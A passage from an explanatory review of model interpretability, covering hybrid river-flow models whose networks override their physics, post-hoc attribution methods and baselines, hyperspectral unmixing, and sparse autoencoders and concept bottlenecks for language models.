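They found better evidence by comparing the sound hybrid with the sound model on its own. Their soil stores had a median correlation of 0.96, so the network had not changed this store's behaviour much. They also plotted the daily parameters for two rivers. A perfect water model would not need its parameters to change. On one river, the parameters that control drainage from the soil rose in dry periods and fell in wet ones, a pattern a hydrologist could accept. On the other, most parameters varied erratically from day to day, and efficiency rose from 0.73 to 0.90.

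### Measuring how much the network intervenes

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They use entropy, which is low when a quantity stays nearly constant and high when its values are widely spread. For a continuous quantity with probability density p, it is

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

The entropy is zero if the values are spread evenly over a range of width 1, and −2.3 if the range has width 0.1. Negative entropies are therefore normal, and only the comparison between models matters.

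The researchers first calculated the entropy of the daily parameters, but this measure was biased against models with fewer parameters. An unnecessary parameter that hardly varies can lower the total, so a water model with one unnecessary parameter scored better than the true model. They then switched to the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the numbers it passes on after processing each day's weather, and gave every network the same number of them. They compared each hybrid with a pure LSTM and took lower entropy in the hybrid to mean that the water model had made the network's task easier.

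To test the measure, they created an artificial river from real rainfall and a single store whose outflow was S^1.2 / 24, where S is the stored water. They then trained hybrids with different water models on this river.

| Water model in the hybrid | Parameters after training | Entropy compared with the pure network |
|---|---|---|
| The true model | Almost constant, at the true values | Lower |
| The true model plus an unnecessary threshold | Threshold at zero, the others at their true values | Lower |
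| One store with the wrong outflow rule | Changing with the flow | Higher |
| Two stores with the wrong outflow rule | Changing with the flow | Highest |

All the hybrids predicted the artificial river almost perfectly, so comparing their accuracy didn't show which physics was right. Ranking them by entropy gave a sensible order. However, the test was easy, because the data had no noise and a true model was available for comparison.

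On real British rivers, adding physics usually raised the network's entropy. The pure network had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, and the sound hybrid had the lowest in only eight. The median entropy was −151.2 for the pure network, −128.2 for the absurd hybrid, −113.1 for the sound hybrid and −111.0 for the single-bucket hybrid. Each network has 64 hidden states, so the pure network's median is what we would get if each state varied independently and uniformly over a range of about 0.09. For the single-bucket hybrid, the range would be about 0.18.

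The entropy figures need some caution because the models were equally accurate in the artificial tests but, as the researchers acknowledge, not on the real basins. A hidden state that barely changes can also sharply lower the total, just as an idle parameter could in the first version of the measure. The figures are better evidence that a network's internal activity differs between models than of exactly how much the network does.

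### How the networks neutralised the water models

The absurd hybrid had lower entropy than the sound one despite its worse physics. To find out why, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues looked inside the hybrids for one river basin, 73014, where the absurd hybrid had the lowest entropy of all.

In the absurd model, all the rain has to pass through the slowest store first. The trained network set this store's parameter so that the amount of water in it stayed almost constant. About as much water therefore left the store each day as entered it, so the store had little effect.

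The soil store should have held water back as well. The share of incoming water that passes through it is

(content / capacity)^β

where β is another parameter. With a content of 80 millimetres, a capacity of 400 and a β of 2, only 4% of new water would pass through. The absurd model had a fixed capacity of about 399 millimetres when it ran alone. In the hybrid, the capacity averaged about 84 millimetres and closely followed the content from day to day. When the two are equal, the share is 100%, and all new water goes straight through.

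The remaining model behaved much like a single bucket with a delay. The stores kept their names in the code, but a hydrologist who took "groundwater" or "soil" literally would have misread the model. The sound hybrid had also changed on this river. Its slowest store was hardly used, and most of the water took the fastest route. Yet its predicted flows looked similar to those of the sound model alone, so a plot of the flows would not have revealed the change.

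Low entropy therefore does not prove that a hybrid follows its physics. The absurd model has several adjustable stores, which the network could easily reshape, while the single bucket gave it fewer ways to compensate. The researchers recommend reading entropy together with plots of the parameters. Low entropy suggests that the physics fits if the parameters stay steady, but that the network has rewritten the model if a store's capacity changes with its content.

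One remedy is to give the network less freedom, but this can reduce accuracy. When the network could vary only β in the sound model and the other seven parameters were fixed, accuracy was only slightly better than with no network. Entropy was higher than when all eight could vary, apparently because all of the network's corrections to the model had to go through one parameter.

They also tried running each water model first and giving its results to an LSTM as extra inputs. This brought the accuracy close to the pure network's but not above it. Only the absurd water model clearly reduced the entropy, which it did in almost 80% of the basins.

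*Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, a conference summary of this work by Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), calls it "risky at best" to claim that a hybrid is interpretable because of the constraints its designers prescribed. The evidence supports that warning for hybrids whose parameters change every day. The warning has less support for designs with fixed parameters and a restrained correction, since the physical parameters of those models were close to their true values in Yin and colleagues' tests.

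### Why use a hybrid at all?

A hybrid is much more accurate than a traditional water model and still tracks where the water goes. Its accuracy is usually similar to or slightly lower than that of a pure network, so choosing it over a pure network requires a reason other than accuracy.

The physics may make a difference in extreme floods. An LSTM's hidden states always lie between −1 and 1, and its prediction is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. With 64 hidden states whose weights average 0.1 in size, the prediction can never exceed the constant by more than 6.4, however hard it rains. Training sets this limit. A water model's outflow has no such limit because it can rise with the amount of stored water.

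In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) tested a hybrid model and pure networks on floods larger than those in the training data. They performed about equally well in most cases, but in the most extreme cases the hybrid had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peaks. In the thesis *Enhancing Hydrological Rainfall-Runoff Simulation Using Machine Learning Methods*, which includes this work, Acuña Espinoza (2025) adds that pure networks did better in areas where the water model's assumptions about how rain becomes river flow were poor.

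Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed, Differentiable hydrologic models for capturing unseen extreme events*, are more positive and conclude that an interpretable structure can make predictions of unseen events more reliable. They hypothesize that their hybrid underestimates peaks less than an LSTM partly because it conserves water. Even if this is correct, it may only be evidence for enforcing the water balance, which the single bucket and the absurd model also do, and not for the particular arrangement of stores that people want to interpret.

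Hybrids are also useful where nobody has the data to train a probe, such as examples of soil moisture, because a hybrid gives a value for every store from the start. A store can lose its original role during training, so users still need an independent way to check its value. The thesis calls the interpretability of such simplified models "more associative" than grounded in strict physical principles.

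The most interesting use may be to improve the physics. In the artificial river test, the network drove the unnecessary threshold to zero and kept the other parameters at their true values. A modeller could then delete the threshold, fix the remaining parameters at those values and remove the network.

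## What do post-hoc explanations add, and when can they be trusted?

In most hybrids and unmixing networks, the user cannot remove the network, so part of the calculation stays opaque. Explaining why the model gave a particular output therefore requires a post-hoc method. The common methods explain different things, and some of the mistrust of them comes from people mistaking one kind of explanation for another.

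### Four methods

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near a single input. As Taskin and colleagues describe it, the method creates many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with the regression's coefficients serving as the explanation. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any model, but each input needs its own regression.

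Gradient attribution uses the model's internals, working backwards through the network's layers to calculate a gradient for each input. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay the same. For an image, researchers often plot the gradients as a saliency map, a heat map that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. In this case the players are the model's inputs. The user first picks a baseline, which is another input to compare with. The computer then switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values and records how much the output changes at each switch. That change can depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

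φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out input i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. With 103 bands there are about 10³¹ sets to try, so SHAP, a popular family of methods, estimates the Shapley values. Some versions replace the single baseline with an average over many inputs.

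To build a probe, like the one that predicted soil moisture from the internal numbers of a river-flow network, a researcher runs the trained network on examples for which she already knows the quantity of interest. She records the network's internal numbers and trains a small model to predict the quantity from them. If the probe works on new examples, the internal numbers contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it. The soil-moisture probe may have worked partly because the network receives weather data as input. Training the same probe on a network with random weights would show how much of the probe's success doesn't depend on what the network learned.

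### Which bands made the estimate 60%?

The least-squares vegetation estimate is simple enough to explain by hand. With the soil and vegetation spectra from the three-band example, it is

vegetation = 0.138 − 2.07 × red + 2.76 × near-infrared − 1.38 × shortwave infrared

The gradient consists of the three weights. If the red reading rises by 0.01, the estimate falls by about two percentage points. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear function, so it would find the same weights.

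Calculating Shapley values also requires a baseline, and pure soil is a natural choice because its estimate is zero. Going from soil to the example pixel changes the bands by (−0.09, 0.12, −0.06). Multiplying each change by its weight gives contributions of 0.19 for red, 0.33 for near-infrared and 0.08 for shortwave infrared, which add up to 0.60. The order in which the bands are switched from soil to pixel values makes no difference because the formula is linear.

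Red has a positive contribution and a negative weight, and both are correct. More red light would lower the vegetation estimate, so the estimate rises because the pixel reflects less red light than soil does. A user who took the positive contribution to mean that more red light indicates more vegetation would be wrong.

This attribution is exact, but it shows only which bands moved the estimate, not what the pixel contains. For the pond pixel, which was 60% vegetation, 30% soil and 10% water, the three contributions are 22.8, 24.8 and 13.8 percentage points, which add up to the least-squares estimate of 61.4%. They don't show that the pixel contains water, because the formula behind the estimate does not include water.

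### Compared with what?

Changing the baseline changes the contributions, even though the pixel and the formula stay the same.

| Baseline | Estimate for the baseline | Red | Near-infrared | Shortwave infrared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure soil | 0% | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Half soil, half vegetation | 50% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Pure vegetation | 100% | −0.12 | −0.22 | −0.06 | −0.40 |
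| Black pixel | 14% | −0.23 | 1.16 | −0.47 | 0.46 |

The first row explains why the estimate is 60% rather than zero, and the third explains why it is not 100%. The black pixel is a poor choice here because it matches no mixture of the two materials. It also reverses the ranking of red and shortwave infrared.

The last row was calculated without requiring fractions to lie between zero and one. Adding that requirement makes the formula nonlinear, so the order of switching matters. If near-infrared switches first, the estimate rises by 86 points, from 14% to 100%. If it switches last, the estimate rises by 60 points, from 0% to 60%. Near-infrared's average contribution over all orders is 79 points.

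Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, in *Carefully Choose the Baseline* (2023), write that an all-zero (black) baseline is very common and the default in many methods, and that geoscientists typically do not discuss the baseline. They trained a small network on climate simulations to estimate the average global temperature, excluding natural fluctuations such as El Niño, from a map of one year's temperatures. For one simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C, and they explained this prediction against four baselines.

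| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | 15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–80 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C |

The contributions measured against the all-zero map came mainly from a wide band around the equator, which roughly reflects the fact that the tropics are warm. Those measured against 1850–80 came from places such as the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the northern Pacific. The second set is what a climate scientist looking for signs of warming would want, but many standard tools would produce the first.

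Mamalakis and colleagues used two methods, deep SHAP and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For each baseline, the two methods gave almost identical maps. The researchers think this is probably because the task was close to linear, so the methods may differ more on harder tasks.

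### Tests with known answers

Explanations of a real network are hard to judge because nobody knows the correct one. People tend to approve of a heat map that highlights a cat's ears, but the network may have used the sofa in the picture to recognise the cat.

A common alternative is the deletion test. Researchers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how quickly the network's confidence falls. This can show that one method is better than another at identifying important inputs. But Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, object that even the best method tested may produce a ranking far from the best possible one.

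They therefore built a problem whose answer they knew. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points and the spatial correlations of real observations. Every grid point had its own function, made of straight segments with different slopes, and the target was the sum of all 458 results. Each point's true contribution, measured against a baseline of zero, is the value of its function. They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps, enough for it to learn the target almost perfectly, and kept the rest for testing the explanations.

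A single grid point shows why some methods fail such a test. Suppose its function rises from 0 with a slope of 2 until the input reaches 1, then falls with a slope of −1. At an input of 1.5, the value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the true contribution is 1.5. The gradient there is −1, and multiplying it by the input gives −1.5, which has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients instead multiplies the input by the average slope between 0 and 1.5, which is 1, and gets the correct 1.5. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity and fails only as a measure of contribution.

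*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses a related benchmark made of pictures of circles and squares. Pixels in circles count towards one class and pixels in squares count against it, so researchers can check whether an explanation method gets the sign of a pixel's contribution right.

These benchmarks are easier than most real problems because they lack interactions between inputs. In the climate benchmark, no grid point affects what another contributes, and Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in more complex physical systems. A method may therefore pass the test and still struggle with interactions, although failing it does show that the method is unreliable.

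In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to check saliency maps without knowing the correct explanation. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output end, and recomputed the maps. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that produces sharper pictures, failed because its maps kept outlining the object in the photograph, much as a simple edge detector would. Passing is only weak evidence that a map can be trusted, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights.

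### Disagreement and deception

Different explanation methods tend to give widely different results for the same model, according to 2022 work by Bordt and colleagues and by Krishna and colleagues, cited by Günther and colleagues. Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the three-band example, the bands rank differently under the soil and black baselines, and both rankings are correct. Researchers therefore need to give all methods the same baseline before comparing them. Any disagreement that remains is more worrying because the user has to choose between explanations, and a company explaining its own model could choose the most flattering one.

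A dishonest company could go further and build a classifier that discriminates while its LIME and SHAP explanations show no discrimination, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. A perturbed loan application might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The deceptive system checks whether an input looks real, then decides by race if it does and by a harmless feature if it does not. The explanation describes the harmless rule because nearly all the queries triggered it. One of their demonstrations used COMPAS data.

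The same problem arises with spectra even when nobody intends to deceive. Switching one band to its soil value while its neighbours keep their vegetation values produces a spike that no material has. Contreras and Bocklitz (2024), in *Spectral zones based SHAP*, warn that changing individual values this way can lead to physically implausible explanations, so they change whole zones of neighbouring bands instead. Ribeiro and Melquiades (2026), in *Spectral Model eXplainer*, also use zones, chosen with expert knowledge. Their explanations were broadly as faithful as those of SHAP and two other methods, so their case for zones rests more on readability and chemical sense than on greater faithfulness.

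### When is a local explanation informative?

An explanation can be true and still tell the user almost nothing. Günther and colleagues (2025) made this idea precise by considering all the functions that a model might be, given what the user knows about it. Learning the model's prediction for one input rules out every function that gives a different prediction, and learning the explanation rules out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set, where complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

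By this standard, many popular methods fail on complex models. If the user knows only that the model is a differentiable function (one with a gradient everywhere), neither its gradient at one input nor a counterfactual is informative. Such a function can have any slope at a given point and still take almost any value a short distance away. Similarly, SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

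Someone who knows only an input's contribution cannot tell whether the output will rise or fall when that input changes. At an input of 1.5, the benchmark's bent line and a straight line with a slope of 1 both have a contribution of 1.5, but if the input rises slightly, the bent line's output falls and the straight line's rises. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally in 2024 that, for sufficiently rich families of models, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model will behave if an input changes. They recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

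Further assumptions can make the explanations informative. Suppose a developer guarantees that the slope of a vegetation estimate with respect to red never changes by more than 10 per unit of reflectance. If the slope at a pixel is −2.07, raising red by 0.1 must lower the estimate by 0.207, give or take 0.05. Without the guarantee, the slope would not limit how much the estimate could change. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP on shallow trees and for counterfactuals on functions with a bounded rate of change. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

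They conclude that current methods would hardly be appropriate for Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The mathematical results support this conclusion when a company supplies one explanation and no other information. They are less of a problem for a researcher who can run the model thousands of times. The results also cover all differentiable functions, including many that no training procedure would produce, so they leave open how much a gradient reveals about a typical trained network. Relying on the gradient would still require knowing how smooth that network is, which a single explanation cannot establish.

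Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, makes the broader complaint that very similar inputs can receive very different explanations, and thinks this is unavoidable whenever a simple model stands in for a complex one. By contrast, the least-squares estimate has the same gradient for every pixel. But if a network's behaviour changes sharply between two similar inputs, a faithful explanation should change too, and the instability is a property of the network. Leonelli's other objection is harder to answer. A person who disputes a LIME explanation is disputing an approximation, and may succeed without challenging the reason for the decision.

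### Uses on hyperspectral models

Researchers mostly apply these methods to hyperspectral classifiers, often to find which bands matter. In *Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging*, Haidar and Oramas (2025) trained two networks to identify land cover in two standard scenes, Pavia University with 103 bands and Salinas with 204. They ranked the bands with three methods: SHAP, using 30 random sets of bands; RISE, which hides a random half of the bands 5,000 times and records the effect on the output; and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network. They then deleted or restored the bands in steps of 20% and scored each band by how much the network's confidence changed.

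Classifiers retrained on as few as 30 of the selected bands were at least as accurate as those trained on all of them. This is useful for building cheaper sensors and faster software, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations were faithful, because neighbouring bands record similar information and many sets of 30 might do well. In the deletion test, Haidar and Oramas deleted a band by replacing it with its average value. Oddly, confidence partly recovered when they replaced the last bands. They suggest this is because the average values are close to what the network saw in training.

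In *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) debugged the winner of a competition to estimate soil properties from aerial images. The winning model inspired one that now runs on a satellite, Intuition-1. About 90% of the winner's predictions fell within a narrow range, so it did badly on unusual soils. Using SHAP, they found that the model relied on less than 1% of its features, a possible reason for the narrow range. To test this, they retrained the model with only three of its 1,200 features. The table gives the average absolute errors.

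| Soil property | All 1,200 features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 22.6 | 23.3 |
| Potassium | 48.4 | 48.7 |
| Magnesium | 31.3 | 32.6 |
| Acidity (pH) | 0.206 | 0.213 |

The errors rose by only 1% to 4%, so the winning model had gained very little from the other 1,197 features. SHAP had suggested this, and the retraining confirmed it. Neither step shows that a better model was possible. Most of the soils in the data were similar, and the images may not contain enough information to pick out the unusual ones.

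A band can matter in one part of an image and not in another. Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, therefore calculate a separate Shapley value for each band in each cell of a grid, while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. For a model that maps burn scars from six bands, an 8-by-8 grid gives 384 values. They also prove that no method can always make the values in each cell add up to that cell's effect while all the values add up to the whole prediction. Suppose a burn scar in either of two cells is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, and both cells contain one. Removing either scar alone changes nothing, so each cell's effect is 0, but all the values together must add up to 1.

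Their method did best in one of their tests, which compares the highest-ranked bands with those that experts use to recognise burns and vegetation. This tests whether an explanation is plausible, so a faithful explanation of a network that relies on the wrong bands should fail.

### Has anyone explained an unmixing network?

Taskin and colleagues reported in 2023 that the unmixing literature had not addressed post-hoc interpretability. That has changed only in part. In *Explainable Feature Engineering for EO Data Analysis*, Suresh, Arun and Porwal (2025) add SHAP to an unmixing framework and apply it to images of the Earth and the Moon. In *A Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithm for Efficient Unmixing*, presented in 2024, Naik, Chakraborty and colleagues use least squares to unmix a detailed aerial image of a site in Namibia and map the abundances of two similar minerals, calcite and dolomite.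 They then train a second model to predict those abundances from coarser images, and use SHAP values to help choose the bands that model uses.

Suresh and colleagues discuss classical unmixing methods, and Naik and colleagues explain a model that imitates the results of one such method. Neither appears to explain an autoencoder that does the unmixing itself, so the part of the gap that matters most for neural networks still seems unaddressed.

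Both groups consider classical unmixing lacking in explanations, whereas Taskin and colleagues call it intrinsically interpretable. These views are compatible because Suresh and colleagues want to know how much each feature contributed, which a list of materials and fractions does not show. But for least squares with known endmembers, the weights already give those contributions, as the three-band example showed. SHAP adds more when the constraints make the formula nonlinear or when the endmembers are also estimated from the image.

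### Finding faults in readable models and hybrids

Post-hoc methods can be useful even when every weight is visible. Suppose a satellite's shortwave infrared detector starts to read 0.05 too low. The estimate for the example pixel rises from 60% to 67% vegetation, which an analyst could mistake for growth after a wet spring. But the contribution of shortwave infrared nearly doubles, from 0.08 to 0.15, while the contributions of the other two bands stay the same. Real growth would have raised all three in proportion. The gap between the measured and predicted spectra would also be largest in shortwave infrared, so the analyst has two reasons to suspect the detector.

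The earlier check on bright and dark grains, which unmixed separate groups of bands, is also post-hoc in its timing, but it relies on the physical model's prediction that the groups should agree.

Hybrid models need such checks more. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues had to plot the trained model's parameters and stores to discover that the network had neutralised the absurd river model. A user who trusted the design because it was interpretable by construction would have missed this.

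The same approach could help explain the encoder, the opaque half of an unmixing autoencoder. In an earlier example, an encoder returned 50% vegetation where least squares gave 60%. If the encoder returns zero for pure soil, its Shapley values against that baseline must add up to 0.50. Values of 0.19, 0.33 and −0.02 would attribute the whole discrepancy to shortwave infrared. If the encoder also uses neighbouring pixels, the user could treat them as a fourth input to see whether they account for the ten-point difference. The user could then test the explanation by changing the suspected input and running the encoder again.

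## What follows for explaining large neural networks?

The user in the last example suspected the encoder because it disagreed with least squares, which she trusted because it follows from how light adds up. But most large neural networks process text or photographs, and there is no accepted equation for what their internal numbers should be.

Domain knowledge can help even when it doesn't supply an equation. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its inner workings are extremely hard to follow, but its design uses the biological fact that parts of a protein that are close together in space have correlated mutation histories. Linguists know a great deal about grammar and meaning, but researchers can't use that knowledge to determine what the 1,500th number inside a language model stands for.

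Researchers therefore rely on other assumptions. Some assume that only a few concepts are active inside the network at any moment, and search for those concepts after training. Others choose the concepts before training and supply them as labels, or restrict how the network's parts can connect.

### Writing a network's state as a sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers called the hidden state for every token. A single number in this list often responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that the network represents more features than the list has numbers, and that each feature is a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list.

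A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from a network that has finished training. It approximates the hidden state h as

h ≈ Wz + b

- W is a table with one column for each feature, which holds that feature's direction.
- z is the list of feature weights. They are never negative, and most are zero.
- b is a constant.

An encoder computes z from h. Training reduces the gap between the two sides of the equation while keeping most of z at zero. To get those zeros, the oldest versions penalize the total weight, whereas a version called TopK keeps only the largest few weights.

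Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and there are three directions: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.6, 0.8). The state (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2 × C and 1.2 × A + 1.6 × B. A penalty on the total weight favours 2 × C, because 2 is less than 2.8. If the network had combined A and B, the autoencoder would reproduce the state perfectly but identify the wrong directions.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* mentions features found in earlier work, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states.

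### How close is this to unmixing?

Apart from the constant, the equation has the same form as the linear mixing model, with W replacing the endmembers and z the abundances. The table compares the Samson image with the autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026).

| | Unmixing Samson | Sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B |
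|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 156 bands per pixel | 2,304 numbers per token |
| Parts | 3 endmembers | 73,728 directions |
| Can a part have negative entries? | No | Yes |
| Limits on the weights | Non-negative, add up to one | Non-negative, mostly zero |
| Meaning of a weight | Share of the ground | Strength of a feature |
| Independent check on a part | Soil sample or library spectrum | None |

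The number of parts affects whether a decomposition is unique. Once Samson's three endmembers are known, only one set of fractions fits best. The autoencoder has 32 directions for every number in the hidden state, so many combinations would reproduce the state even if every direction were correct. The only basis for choosing among them is the preference for few active features.

There is also no agreed number of features. Korznikov and colleagues set it to 32 times the size of the hidden state because that is a standard setting, whereas an analyst can at least walk through a field and count the materials. The weights also have no fixed total, so an analyst can't use their sum to detect a missing part, as was possible when the pond pixel's fractions added up to only 90%.

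The comparison is an analogy, since a hidden state is not made of light, but the two fields share some mathematics. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) presents sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation as the same optimisation problem with different constraints. Non-negative matrix factorisation is also a standard tool for blind unmixing.

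### Do two training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of the two runs and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

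This threshold would be far too loose for spectra. The soil and vegetation in the three-band example have a similarity of 0.89, so they would count as the same feature. The threshold is stricter for hidden states, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles.

Only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared between runs on Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. On a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and after nine runs about 35% of a run's features had appeared in no other run. Some of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the hidden states, not a complete list of what the model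 uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, an older language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. They compared only the decoder directions, which makes a match easier. The table shows three types of autoencoder, each with about 60 active features per token.

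| How the autoencoder limits the weights | Variation reproduced | Features in at most 5% of other runs | Features in at least 95% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the total weight | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Only the 64 largest weights (TopK) | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The types that reproduced the hidden states best were the least repeatable. Longer training made TopK's features more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

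Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some stable features damaged the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to surface details, such as a particular string of letters.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs on GPT-2 filled nearly the same region of the space of hidden states, so they were not simply noise, but each run divided that region differently. Similarly, in the scene without pure pixels, the analyst could find the line between soil and vegetation but not the right two points on it. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution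 that this may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

### Anchoring the features to the data

Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994, is one way to make the parts more repeatable. It describes every data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes and requires each archetype to be a weighted average of data points. Zouaoui and colleagues used it for unmixing, where the archetypes are endmembers and the data points are pixels. Fel and colleagues applied the same restriction to the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

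Averaging over hundreds of millions of data points would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first condensed the data into 32,000 cluster centres. Each direction is a weighted average of these centres plus a small correction that lets the direction move slightly outside the data. They tested the method on DINOv2, a network that processes images, and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched features from different runs. A TopK autoencoder reproduced 89.5% of the variation with a stability of 0.54, while the archetypal version reproduced 89.3% with a stability of 0.93. Convex matrix factorisation, an older method, was equally stable but reproduced only 55.5%.

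This is a large gain in repeatability with almost no downside, but repeatable features may still be wrong. In the scene without pure pixels, strict archetypal analysis would return the same false endmembers every time, because no weighted average of the pixels is pure vegetation. A language or image model could likewise have a feature that always occurs with others, and no average of its hidden states would isolate that feature.

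Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the features were correct. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether the autoencoder had a separate feature for each kind of object. The archetypal version identified which objects were present with 94% to 96% accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The ordinary scores are less impressive than they sound, because always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80% if the 9 to 20 kinds of object in each dataset were equally common.

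### Would random features do as well?

Korznikov and colleagues built a harder test with artificial hidden states. Each state had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. The researchers gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones, which nobody knows for a real model. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the true features, and the other three found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

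JumpReLU was among those three, although Gerasimov and colleagues found it more repeatable than TopK on GPT-2. The data were different, but the contrast is another reason not to treat repeatability as proof of correctness.

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with three partly random versions. One version kept the directions fixed at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder. The third let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or higher. The table shows the reported scores, where higher is better.

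| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the hidden states | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Matching a written explanation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a known concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying, because intervening on a feature is supposed to show that the model uses it. The third version is less random than it sounds, though. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still get 36% of its squared length from training, which may be enough to pick up something real. The results show that passing these tests does not validate a set of features, but they do not show that trained features are meaningless.

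Checking stability may reveal some failures that the other tests miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Written explanations of the features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared across runs.

### Naming the parts before training

In a concept bottleneck model, people name the features in advance, so nobody has to search for them later. The network first predicts these labelled concepts, then uses only those predictions to predict the answer. A network that identifies birds might first score "red wings" and "hooked beak", then add up the scores using different weights for each species. A user who sees that the network has missed the red wings can correct that score and get a new answer. Training requires examples with labels for both the concepts and the answer.

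The labels specify what each score should mean, but a score can also carry other information, a problem called leakage. Suppose a network scores news articles for the concept "sports" and gives 0.90 to reports about men's matches and 0.95 to reports about women's. A reader would take both scores to mean that the article is about sports. The last layer could use the 0.05 difference to infer the players' gender, and training will encourage this if it improves the predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also uses sports and gender as an example of leakage. The model's arithmetic is still exact, but the label no longer describes all the information in the score. The stores in the river models similarly kept names that no longer fitted.

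Koh and colleagues, who introduced concept bottlenecks in 2020, counter leakage by training the concept predictor separately. They train the last layer on the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores, so it can't learn to use signals hidden in those scores. But a fixed list of concepts cannot cover everything in a photograph or a text, so later designs add unlabelled concepts to capture the rest.

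### A language model with a concept library

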